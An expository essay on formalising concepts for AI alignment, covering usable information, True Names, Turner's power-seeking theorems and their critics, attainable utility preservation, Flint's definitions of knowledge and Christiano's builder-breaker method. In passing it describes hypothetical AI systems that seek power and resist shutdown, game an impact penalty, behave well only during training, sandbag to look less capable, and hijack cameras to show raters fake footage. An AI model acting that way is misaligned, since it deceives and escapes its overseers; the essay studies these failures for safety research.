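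For an observer limited to feasible computations, the first hash has practically no usable information about the second, provided that the hash function is as hard to reverse as cryptographers believe. (Nobody has proved that any such function exists.) If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as Shannon's mutual information. If the observer can only fit straight lines, with errors that follow a bell curve of fixed width, usable information is Pearson's squared correlation multiplied by the variance of Y, up to the choice of units. So Pearson's formula does measure information for an observer with these limits, and the engineer's mistake was to assume that the enemy could only fit straight lines.

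Usable information lacks two properties that seemed obvious earlier. It isn't symmetric, since X is very useful for predicting its own hash, but the hash is nearly useless for recovering X. Processing the data can also increase it. Decrypting a text, for example, makes its contents usable, whereas processing can never increase Shannon's measure. Requiring symmetry would have excluded the measure that handles the hash correctly. To use it, a researcher must specify what the observer can compute, which may be hard when the observer is an unknown adversary. Zero mutual information is safer in that case because it leaves no usable information for any observer.

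A uniqueness proof therefore singles out a formula only relative to the stated requirements, and different uses justify different requirements. Variance is a more familiar example. A commenter suspected that it was ad hoc, because one could measure spread by the average distance from the mean instead of the average squared distance. Others answered that variance is the only right choice for predicting the spread of large sums. Suppose one gamble pays 1 or −1 with equal chances, and another pays 2 or −2 with a chance of a quarter each and otherwise nothing. Both have an average distance from the mean of 1, but their variances are 1 and 2. After a hundred rounds, the typical spread of the total is 10 for the first and about 14 for the second. Plain distances are the right choice for other problems, such as choosing a meeting point for people spread along a road so that they walk as little as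 possible in total.

### The dispute over equitability

Statisticians have had a real dispute of this kind, also about correlation and mutual information. In *Detecting Novel Associations in Large Data Sets*, David Reshef, Yakir Reshef and colleagues (2011) introduced the maximal information coefficient (MIC), a score for finding relationships in data sets with too many variables for anyone to examine every pair. To compute it, one lays grids of various sizes over a scatterplot, calculates the mutual information between row and column for each grid, adjusts for the grid's size and keeps the highest result. Reshef and colleagues wanted the score to be equitable, meaning that it should give similar values to equally noisy relationships of different shapes, such as a line and a parabola.

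In *Equitability, Mutual Information, and the Maximal Information Coefficient* (2014), Justin Kinney and Gurinder Atwal turned this idea into a formal condition. Suppose Y equals some function f(X) plus noise, where the noise may depend on f(X) but has no other connection with X. An equitable score must then depend only on the squared correlation between f(X) and Y. They proved that only a trivial score, which gives every such relationship the same value, meets this condition.

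The proof uses the fact that the same data can have more than one description. Let X be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let Y equal X. One description is "Y is X, with no noise", which gives a squared correlation of 1. Another is "Y is X², plus noise", where the noise is 0, 0 and −2 for X = 0, 1 and 2. This is allowed because the noise depends only on X², and it gives a squared correlation of about 0.92. The data are the same, so the score must be the same under both descriptions. Other choices of function bring the squared correlation close to zero, so an equitable score would have to be the same for a clean relationship and an extremely noisy one.

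Reshef and colleagues replied the same year that they had not proposed this condition. They had described equitability informally and claimed, based on simulations, that their score roughly equals the squared correlation for a large collection of functions and kinds of noise. Because the theorem concerns exact equality, they argued that it exposed no error in their work and that approximate equitability was still a sensible goal for exploring data.

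A proof about the exact condition doesn't refute a claim about rough agreement. The second description in the proof also stretches the word "noise", since a gap of exactly −2 whenever X is 2 isn't random. If the noise must average zero at every value of X, then f(X) has to be the average of Y at that value, which rules out the alternative descriptions. The squared correlation between Y and its average given X then meets the condition exactly. But this score can be useless for the secret messages. If the eavesdropper sees the square of the secret number, the average of the secret is zero whatever she sees, so the score is 0 even though she gains 0.918 bits of information about the number.

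The reply also has a weakness, because whether scores are "roughly equal for a large collection of functions" depends on which functions are in the collection. Kinney and Atwal proposed instead that if Y depends on X only through f(X), the score between X and Y should equal the score between f(X) and Y. They recommended mutual information, which satisfies this condition. The condition keeps the idea that the shape of a relationship should not matter, but it no longer defines "equally noisy", which was half of the original request.

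### True Names and their critics

A year later, in *Why Agent Foundations*, Wentworth used the example of information again to answer people who think every definition is an imperfect proxy that will eventually fail. This time a piece of electronic equipment leaks the secret by radio. The designers make the correlation between the radio signal and the internal signals zero, but a clever adversary still recovers the secret using more complicated statistics. If they had made the mutual information zero, no adversary could have recovered the secret from the radio signal. Wentworth therefore regards mutual information as a True Name. He hopes to find True Names for other concepts, such as "optimiser" and "goal", which could be used to inspect a trained AI system for goals that nobody intended. His "acid test" for a True Name is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the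 formula also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

The first version of the essay described a True Name as a sufficiently precise formulation. Scott Garrabrant, one of the two researchers behind *Embedded Agency*, objected that precision seemed far from the important feature. In one sense precision is the opposite of generality, and a True Name has to be general. He thought robustness to optimisation was closer but still only a consequence of having the right concept, just as being hard to push is a consequence of inertia and doesn't explain what inertia is. Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust" and agreed that robustness was not the full answer, though it might be a sufficient condition. Pearson's coefficient supports Garrabrant's objection, since it is perfectly precise without being a True Name.

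Another commenter objected to the example itself, arguing that nobody can confirm that the mutual information between two physical signals is zero, because that would take infinitely many measurements, and that in practice it will never be exactly zero. If two independent fair coins are each tossed three times and both land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information calculated from the sample is 0.918 bits, although the true value is zero.

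Wentworth answered that Goodhart failures concern generalisation, not approximation, so a very small leak is tolerable. He is right about small leaks if they are measured by mutual information. Pinsker's inequality implies that a signal carrying at most 0.001 bits about a secret cannot raise the chance of guessing the secret by as much as two percentage points, whatever method is used. A small correlation does not guarantee this. In the example with three values, the eavesdropper doubled her success rate even though the correlation was exactly zero. The limit on mutual information has to apply to everything the adversary receives, because many small leaks can add up.

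The critic was not satisfied, because finite samples don't guarantee even an approximate value. Wentworth replied that people can design a system in which a quantity is small even if it is hard to calculate for arbitrary systems, just as programmers avoid infinite loops although no general method can detect them all. The critic answered that programmers can read their code, whereas physicists have only observations of a system they did not write. A third commenter suggested a thick lead wall. Wentworth's reply and the lead wall suggestion help an engineer who can choose how to build the equipment, but they are less help to someone inspecting a neural network produced by training, which is one of the uses Wentworth has in mind.

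The result also depends on which leaks the formula is applied to. Suppose the secret is a single bit and the equipment also generates a random bit. Its power consumption reveals the random bit, and its radio signal reveals whether the two bits differ. Each leak by itself has zero mutual information with the secret, but anyone who observes both can work out the secret. The definition covers this case, because the two leaks together have one bit of mutual information with the secret, but the designers have to know about both. One commenter said, and Wentworth agreed, that a True Name protects against clever uses of the leaks that designers know about, and at best guides their search for the ones they don't, such as vibrations or magnetic coupling between components.

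Newer philosophical work on proxies shows how a correct theorem can rest on the wrong condition. Neth examines Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for when maximising a proxy ends badly. The condition, Compactness, requires that for every level of true value, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is bounded in every direction. Neth finds the condition both too weak and too strong. It holds for the planner who maximises happiness and ignores beauty, even from the starting point where doing so is a slight improvement. Rescaling true value so that it never drops below zero makes the condition fail, although every comparison between states is unchanged and the planner still ends in the same corner.

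His replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some feature missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. When this holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than at the start. The condition holds for the planner who starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, but not for the one who starts with 2 of each. It depends only on how the states rank from better to worse, so rescaling can't affect it.

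Neth's argument doesn't rule out True Names, since it concerns proxies that leave something out, and zero mutual information leaves out nothing that matters for secrecy. It is a bigger problem for the hope of treating human values the same way. Neth thinks we usually can't write down everything we care about, and he considers whether uniqueness theorems could solve this problem. Standard results in decision theory show that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising a utility function, and for preferences over gambles that function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. One could then require an AI system to obey the axioms without writing down a utility function. Neth replies that such a system could still kill everyone, because the axioms don't restrict what it prefers.

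## Correct theorems about a narrower concept: the case of power

Neth's reply concerns an AI system whose preferences nobody has restricted. Some researchers think they can still predict part of what such a system would do, because a few things are useful for almost any purpose. A machine has to stay on, for example, whether it is fetching coffee or proving theorems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called these things convergent instrumental goals, and people who worry about AI catastrophes often include power among them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into mathematics. Its theorems can be correct and still mislead, because "power", "seek" and "tend" have technical meanings that readers easily mistake for the ordinary ones.

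### Power as average optimal value

The setting is reinforcement learning, where an agent moves between the states of a small model world and collects rewards. A reward function R gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and it is optimal for R if no other policy collects more reward. Turner and colleagues start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They treat each reward function as a goal and define the power of being in state s as

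POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The symbols mean the following:

- γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as reward now, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.
- V\*(s, γ), the optimal value, is the total discounted reward that an agent starting in s expects if it follows the best policy for R.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over where it starts.
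- E is the average over reward functions, weighted by a probability distribution D that the researcher chooses.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

If the agent can never leave a state with reward r, and γ is 0.9, the agent's total discounted reward is 10r. Subtracting r leaves 9r, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives r. The POWER of such a state is therefore its average reward under D.

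An agent is in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to a room the agent can never leave, and the right door leads to a hall from which it can enter any of three other such rooms. The rewards of the four rooms are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

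If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the room on the left has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hall has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. This equals the probability of going right only by coincidence. Squaring every reward lowers the two POWER values to 1/3 and 3/5 but leaves the probability at 3/4.

Turner and colleagues wanted a result that doesn't depend on independent draws, so they define "most" by counting. For any reward function, they consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. They say an action tends to be optimal if at least as many reassignments favour it as favour its rival. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four rooms, there are 24 arrangements, and in 18 of them the 4 is behind the right-hand door.

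The theorems extend this to larger worlds. Roughly, if the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, with the same structure but different states, then the action with more options tends to be optimal. For agents that care only about the long run, comparing the sets of states where they can end up is enough. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single game-over state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

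The definition doesn't make this result a tautology. Turner and colleagues describe a world in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the action leading to less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3. Going through the state with more POWER gives access to an extra final state but is a detour for most reward functions.

### Reading the theorems back into English

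The proofs assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. The agent's goal must be a reward for each state, added up over time, and the agent must pursue it perfectly. The proofs also require the right symmetry between the agent's options. The result about shutdown applies to an agent that cares only about the long run. An agent that cares only about the next step would compare the reward for the room on the left with the reward for the hall, and if both come from the same distribution, it would go left half the time.

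Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few real systems meet these conditions, because learned policies are rarely optimal and in many real tasks the agent can't see the whole state. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but this is a conjecture.

Even where the conditions hold, "most reward functions" is a count that gives every reassignment the same weight, not an estimate of which goals engineers will choose or training will produce. If engineers put the highest reward in the room on the left, going left is certain to be optimal. Turner and colleagues make this point too, adding that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

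POWER depends on the distribution D. If the only reward function gives 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the off state has the highest possible POWER, although in ordinary English a machine that is off for good has no power. Turner and colleagues recover the ordinary view that shutdown means low power by counting over reassignments of reward to states, so that result depends on the count as well as the formula.

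The formula also assumes that the agent knows the best policy for every goal. Someone choosing from a rack of lottery tickets has a winning policy, which is to pick the right ticket, but nobody would say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues discuss this case and give an example in which one path leads to two final states that are easy to reach. Another path leads to three, but two of these can each be reached only by one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. With uniform rewards, the easy path has a POWER of 2/3 and the other has 3/4. An agent that doesn't know the special actions can expect a reward of only 1/2 on the second path, so it would do better on the easy one. Their modified definition replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows.

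An action "seeks" more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. This definition requires no plan or motive, and it has an odd consequence for actions that the agent can undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can go back and forth between two states in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards, where γ is the discount factor. If a very patient agent (γ close to 1) can seize a factory in one step and hand it back in the next, it has almost the same POWER with or without the factory. One can defend this by saying that anyone able to take the factory at will already has power over it. But the factory's owners are worried about the seizure itself, which barely changes the agent's POWER.

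The formula for POWER doesn't include other agents. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents. Yet in their discussion they also write, "Average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible." In the theorem, shutdown is a state that the agent enters or avoids, and nobody is there to deactivate it. They are more careful in the conclusion, where they say the results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

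The theorem applies to any single final state, not only to being off, so it equally implies that a robot tends not to spend eternity idling in one particular spot on the floor. If the rooms in the corridor are relabelled so that the one on the left is "running" and the three on the right are "off in the kitchen", "off in the garage" and "off in the garden", shutdown is instead optimal with probability 3/4. A modeller could fairly object that a running machine usually has many more possible futures than one that is off. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the world that she must build into the model before applying the theorem.

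The tendency also depends on the form of the goals. Turner has agreed that it might disappear if random goals assign values to complete histories of the world instead of to states. An agent that presses one of two buttons ten times has 1,024 possible histories, 512 beginning with each button. If each history gets its own independent value, neither button is more likely to be the best first choice, whatever the buttons do.

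### Turner's reservations

An early critic told Turner that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. The critic argued that in anything like the real world, an optimal policy would be impossibly complex and more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Turner answered that physicists learn how cows roll downhill by first imagining spherical cows. He later added a note to the exchange saying that the critic had been right, and that failing to listen was a serious error that had made his work much less impactful.

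Turner's other main regret concerns the word "reward". During training, reward is a signal that an algorithm uses to adjust a neural network. The finished network need not aim at reward, or contain anything like the reward function. A theorem about most reward functions is therefore not a theorem about most goals that a trained system might have. Turner has said that the paper very strongly conflates the two, and has added disclaimers to it. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using their own utility function, and he remains proud of the paper within its scope.

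In an essay on the danger of suggestive terminology, Turner includes "power-seeking", "reward" and "optimal" in a long list of terms that can distort people's thinking. He quotes an old warning that AI programmers who name a program's main loop "understand" are begging the question, and should instead call it "G0034" and see whether they can still convince anyone that it understands. Rewording the title of his own paper in this way gives something like "Optimal policies tend to reach states with high average optimal value". That is closer to what the paper proves, and readers can see that a conclusion about AI taking control needs more argument.

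In a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They show that a decision procedure only needs to be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. This covers many imperfect agents, and even agents that minimise their own utility. In the corridor, an agent that wants the worst of the four rooms also goes right with probability 3/4, since the worst room is equally likely to be any of them.

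The sequel answers much of the complaint about perfect agents. It also makes "seek" a less natural word for the result, which holds because one side has more outcomes than the other. Whether the result applies to a trained system depends on how training selects goals and how the system turns them into plans. Turner has since argued that no result of this kind follows from facts about the world alone, because each needs an assumption about how the AI chooses.

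### The philosophical dispute

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also imagines agents with randomly selected desires, but uses decision theory to work out what they would choose. He finds that rationality favours choices that leave less to chance, because a coin toss between two outcomes can never be better than both. It also favours choices that preserve the agent's present desires. He does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals. He also warns that if one defines power as, for instance, the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without cost, then it is trivially true that power is worth having.

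Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to show that the claim contains some non-trivial truth. He replaces the sum of rewards over time with an arbitrary utility function over a finite set of final outcomes. From a given position, an agent can achieve a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent's utilities are random, and Tarsney assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no assignment of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent is almost certain to care about something.

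Tarsney then compares several meanings of "more power". In the simplest, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. He proves that a random agent is more likely to choose this position than the other. This choice isn't certain, because the extra lotteries may be of no use to the agent. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the position with the larger set with probability 1.

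These definitions require the larger set to contain the smaller one. The result fails under a more flexible definition that compares only how much influence the agent has, ignoring which outcomes it can influence. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the names of the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into the first lottery from going down. Going down also offers a second lottery, so it gives more power by this definition. But the third outcome always has the same probability, so the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, and these preferences are equally likely. The second lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

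Tarsney grants that his positive results are elementary, but notes that they imply an agent will make sacrifices for power. Suppose the best an agent can expect is 0.6 from its present position and 0.7 from a more powerful one, and that a failed attempt to reach the more powerful one yields 0. The agent will make the attempt as long as the chance of failure is below one in seven. The results also cover some of the more specific goals on the usual lists, such as survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, so if it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power.

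This comparison often fails because real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options, which limits what anyone can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He thinks agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power are easier to predict. An agent that could bring about any lottery would have a set that contains every other set, so the comparison would always be possible.

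David Thorstad is more sceptical. His *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what the theorems contribute to the case that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. Tarsney reads him as finding that they give it no strong support, and agrees that the existing theorems depend on fairly specific assumptions about goals and environments. Thorstad's more recent *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a step that precedes the mathematics. Bostrom's definition concerns what would raise the chance of a goal being achieved (Goal Realization), but the argument for catastrophe needs a claim about what agents will actually do (Goal Pursuit). Agents have several goals and don't always sacrifice the rest for one, just as few people rob banks to pay their mortgages even though the money would help many of them.

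A defender of the theorems can answer that a utility function is supposed to represent everything the agent cares about, including any reluctance to rob banks. If the agent is rational, it will then do what is optimal. This closes Thorstad's gap inside the model, but leaves the question of which utility functions training will produce. The random utility functions now include those of agents that care a great deal about people, and the theorems give no reason to think that training will rarely produce such agents. Thorstad asks for evidence that artificial agents would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the worry that a desire for power may not lead agents that far. They observe that nation-states seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare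 of people elsewhere.

### Measuring an agent's impact

Turner handled the gap between concept and formula more explicitly in his work on impact, which is about how to stop an AI system from causing large side effects while it does its job. He proposed that an event has an impact on us when it changes our ability to achieve our goals. He also conjectured that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reason to gain power. If so, we could tell an agent to make paperclips without gaining power, and people would keep their ability to get what they want.

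His method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP). As he explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), it takes the reward for a task and subtracts a penalty for how much the agent changes its ability to achieve a range of other goals. In the first experiments these other goals were random reward functions. In symbols, the agent's score for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ × the average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

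where Qᵢ is how well the agent could still do at the i-th other goal, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Turner used a separate name, AUP-conceptual, for the idea of an agent that is penalised for changes in its power "in the intuitive sense", and warned readers not to confuse this with any of the formulas. The formula differs from the idea in that it measures the agent's abilities, although the purpose was to protect ours, and replaces power with performance on a list of goals.

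An agent can exploit the second difference. As an invented example, suppose a paperclip-making agent can earn 10 by working normally. The other goals on its list are painting walls and stacking boxes, and it could score 0.5 at each. If it builds a robot that obeys all its orders, it earns 100 from paperclips, but its ability at both other goals rises to 0.9. With λ at 300 the penalty is 120, so working normally is better for the agent. It could instead build a robot that makes paperclips, keeps people out of the factory and ignores every order about walls or boxes. The agent's ability at the listed goals stays at 0.5, so the penalty is zero and it keeps the full 100.

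The formula assigns this agent no impact, but the agent has gained the kind of power that AUP-conceptual was meant to penalise. If paperclips were added to the list, the formula would detect the second robot, but it would also penalise the agent for repairing its own machine, because a repair makes the agent better at producing paperclips.

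## Testing definitions by counterexample: the case of knowledge

The robot that ignores every order about walls and boxes is a counterexample, a case that fits the definition but not the intended concept, or the reverse. Anyone who understands the concept can invent one without running an experiment or proving a theorem. Philosophers have tested definitions of knowledge this way for decades, and in 2021 Alex Flint, an independent alignment researcher, used the same method to look for a definition that would apply to machines.

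### Gettier's two cases

On a familiar account, someone knows a thing if she believes it, it is true, and she has good reason to believe it. Philosophers call this justified true belief. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) uses two short hypothetical cases to argue against this definition, including versions by Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer.

In the first counterexample, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but he doesn't know it, because its truth depends on the coins in his own pocket, which he never counted.

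In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers, "Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona." Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, and Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona.

Gettier states the argument's two assumptions at the start: a person can have good reason to believe something false, and whatever she correctly deduces from a justified belief is justified too. Given these, the stories show that the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. They don't show that any of the three is unnecessary, so an obvious response is to add a fourth.

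One candidate is that the belief must not rest on anything false, since Smith relied on a false belief both times. But suppose a driver passes through a district with dozens of painted barn fronts. She happens to look at the only real barn and thinks, "That's a barn." Her belief rests on nothing false, yet she would have thought the same about any of the fronts. Many philosophers say she doesn't know that it is a barn, while others say she does, because she is looking straight at a barn in good light. A general recipe for such cases is to take a justified belief, add some bad luck that would normally make it false, and then add some good luck that makes it true after all.

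The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports no consensus that any repair of the three-part definition has succeeded. The search for necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge is more recent than is often assumed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* calls it a "convenient fiction" that philosophers had widely accepted the three-part definition, and Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, traces the search to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s.

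### What Flint needed the definition for

Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, had a practical problem, whereas Gettier asked about a word that people already use well enough. Flint wanted to recognise machines that might gain great influence over the future, and he guessed that a machine must have knowledge of its surroundings before it can have power over them. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner that unexpectedly learns a lot about the behaviour of the people in the house, so its owner might want to switch it off.

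The more serious use for a definition is detecting deception. Training can produce a network that nobody understands, and that network might work out that it is in training and behave well only until its makers release it. It would first have to acquire knowledge about its training, so seeing that knowledge accumulate would give a warning. Questioning the network would not help, because it could lie. A reader suggested measuring its knowledge by the bets it is willing to make, but Flint answered that the network might lose money on purpose to look less intelligent. He therefore wanted a definition that someone could apply to the network's internals.

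He set two main requirements for the definition. It had to count anything that steers the future towards a goal as accumulating knowledge, and it had to be in terms of physics, without taking "agent" or "computer" as basic ideas. Knowledge, as defined, did not have to be practical to measure. He used the example of a closed shipping container full of animals, plants and computers, and asked what would make it true that knowledge is accumulating in a given region inside it.

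### Resemblance and mutual information

The first candidate definition is that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region comes to look more like its surroundings. One could make this exact by comparing the brightness of each point on a map with that of the matching patch of land and checking how well one predicts the other. A coastline chart meets this definition, as do figurines on a military planning table whose positions match those of real towns.

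The counterexample is the same chart stored as a computer file. The electric charges in the memory look nothing like a coast, and a single snapshot of the computer gives no clue which charges stand for which bay. Finding that out would require comparing the charges stored for different coasts.

The second candidate does this. Someone sets up the container many times, with its contents in different places, and calculates the mutual information between the region and everything else. This is Shannon's measure, in bits, of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a computer with a camera searches for an object that is equally likely to be in any of eight places. Its memory has zero bits of information about the object's position before the search and three bits afterwards, whatever encoding the programmer chose, so the problem of the file doesn't arise.

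But the light that reaches the camera also falls on the metal case around the computer, where it disturbs atoms and electrons. With perfect instruments, someone could work out the object's position from the case. Flint makes the same point about a rock orbiting the Earth. The rock takes up an enormous amount of information about human affairs from light reflected off the planet, so by this definition it is learning about us.

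One reader doubted that the computer's case has this information. Stray light from elsewhere might scramble the imprint, just as the random bit hid the secret one in the equipment's radio signal. This objection holds only if the scrambling is complete. Suppose each imprint points to the correct half of the container 51 per cent of the time. One imprint carries about 0.0003 bits, but a million independent ones together identify the correct half almost with certainty. Another reader suggested a more promising test, which is whether the information survives a small disturbance. Shifting a few atoms would ruin the record in the rock but leave a ship's chart as good as before.

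Self-knowledge causes a separate difficulty. A computer that examines its own chip with an electron microscope is learning about itself. But the mutual information between any object and itself equals the object's entropy, regardless of how much the object has found out, so by this measure even a rock has complete knowledge of itself.

### A recording and a model made from it

*Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* (Flint, 2021) considers a third candidate, meant to separate usable records from stray imprints by a physical criterion. The electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but engineers sort these arrangements into two groups, "high" and "low". Knowing which cells are high and which are low is enough to predict the next pattern, without knowing where any electron is. Flint calls a grouping with this property a digital abstraction layer.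 Most groupings don't have it. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, knowing whether each row has an odd or even number of cells that are on is not enough to predict whether that number will be odd or even at the next step.

The definition then counts only the information in the groups, so knowledge is the mutual information between a region's high-level state (such as its pattern of highs and lows) and the detailed physical state of the whole system. This definition covers computer memory and DNA, whose four bases are also groups of atomic arrangements. Flint expected it to exclude the marks that light leaves on a rock.

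A data recorder is a counterexample to this definition. Suppose a vacuum cleaner records every minute for a year which rooms have people in them, making 525,600 entries per room. It then condenses these into a short rule that predicts when the owner will be alone, and deletes the recordings. The rule comes entirely from the recordings, so it cannot contain more information about the household than they did, and almost certainly contains far less. The definition therefore implies that the vacuum has lost knowledge. Flint says he would be mildly concerned to find recordings in his vacuum, and much more concerned to find sophisticated models of human psychology.

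This time the problem extends beyond the particular definition. Thinking about old observations is one of the main ways of coming to know something, but it cannot raise mutual information. Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information would handle the recorder better, but it assumes an observer, and Flint wanted a definition that did not start from an agent.

A reader also found a mathematical fault. The detailed state of the whole system determines the high-level state of any region in it, so the mutual information between the two is just the entropy of the high-level state. A computer that fills its memory with the results of a thousand internal coin tosses would therefore count as having a thousand bits of knowledge without having observed anything. Flint accepted the objection and said he had overlooked it. He could remove the fault by leaving the region out of "the whole system",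 but then the computer with the microscope would again count as learning nothing from studying its own chip, a problem he had hoped the layers would solve.

### Knowledge as commitment

Flint's fourth attempt, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), looked at how knowledge affects behaviour instead of at information. He imagines a computer searching the sky for a satellite, with enough power to send it one message. At the start, the computer is about equally likely to succeed wherever the satellite is. Just before it transmits, it will succeed if the satellite is where the computer estimates it to be and fail if the satellite is elsewhere. As the computer gains knowledge, its success depends more and more on how the world actually is.

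The test he builds from this is a kidnapping. One lets a machine run in one environment for a while, moves it suddenly to another, and compares its performance there with how it would have done had it been there all along. The machine has as much knowledge of its first environment as its performance suffers, on average, from such moves. If T(e′) is the time it normally needs in environment e′, and T(e → e′) is the time it needs there after someone has moved it from e, its knowledge of e could be written as

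average over e′ of [T(e → e′) − T(e′)].

A go-kart that uses a camera to plan its path through the coming turn might normally take a left turn in 10 seconds, but need 14 if the left turn replaces a right turn at the last moment. Its score is the difference, 4. A cruder kart drives straight until it hits the wall, corrects a little and drives on. It takes 20 seconds with or without the switch, so its score is 0. Adding a data recorder to the crude kart doesn't change how it drives, so the score stays at 0. The third definition got this case wrong.

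The test fails in the case of a sailing ship that sinks after its crew has drawn an accurate chart of a coast but before anyone has used the chart. Nobody's actions ever depended on the chart, so by the test's standard there was no knowledge aboard. Flint thinks that would be a strange conclusion, because anyone who boarded the ship could have watched the crew make an accurate map.

The test also counts some things as knowledge that are not. Suppose the crude kart bends its axle on a rough track. If it is then moved to another track, it will do worse than if it had been there from the start, so the test counts the damage as knowledge of the rough track. The score also depends on which replacements the test allows. Flint describes a person from an isolated community who learns to use a search engine. She now relies on search engines giving correct answers, but the test detects this only if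 it includes worlds in which they don't.

John Wentworth suggested a different model in a comment on Flint's essay. A medieval smith might want to treat iron differently depending on its composition. If he can't tell two kinds of iron apart, he has to treat them alike. If someone hands him a note whose contents depend on which kind he has, he no longer has to. In this model, information is whatever removes such a constraint. The chart on the sinking ship would count, because the crew could have steered by it. The drawback is that the definition again has to start with an agent and its possible actions.

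Flint's sequence *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021) ends with a review of the philosophical literature and no fifth definition. In a summary that Flint approved, Rohin Shah wrote that defining knowledge as a growing correspondence between map and territory is not tenable. The four attempts still narrowed the problem. Correspondence is everywhere, so it can't distinguish a chemistry textbook from a stone, and the difference has to do with how ready the information is for use.

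Readers proposed more definitions. One measured knowledge as K(x) − K(x|r), where K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the fact x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest one that prints it when given the object r. This needs no probabilities and applies to a single object, such as an inscribed rock that arrives from space. Its proposer soon withdrew it after noticing that she had confused a program's length with its running time. For example, the program "try every number until one has this cryptographic hash" is short, so by this measure the hash contains the number, although the program would never finish in practice. Another reader proposed that actionable knowledge is a sufficiently simple representation of a fact. Flint replied that notches in a piece of wood could record the moon's path very simply and still be much less useful than a textbook of Newtonian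 mechanics in a complicated file format.

### Builder and breaker

In that exchange, the readers proposed definitions and Flint looked for counterexamples. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) describes doing both jobs himself, but for training methods rather than definitions. He alternates between proposing a method that might produce an AI that does not deceive its makers and thinking of a plausible story in which the method fails. He rejects the method if he finds one such story, even if he has no idea how likely it is. He works this way for speed, because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice.

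In one of his examples, an AI predicts what its cameras will show if it carries out a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they would rate highest. In the failure he describes, the AI understands the world better than its raters do. It finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and makes them show pleasant fake footage, which looks better than any real future could.

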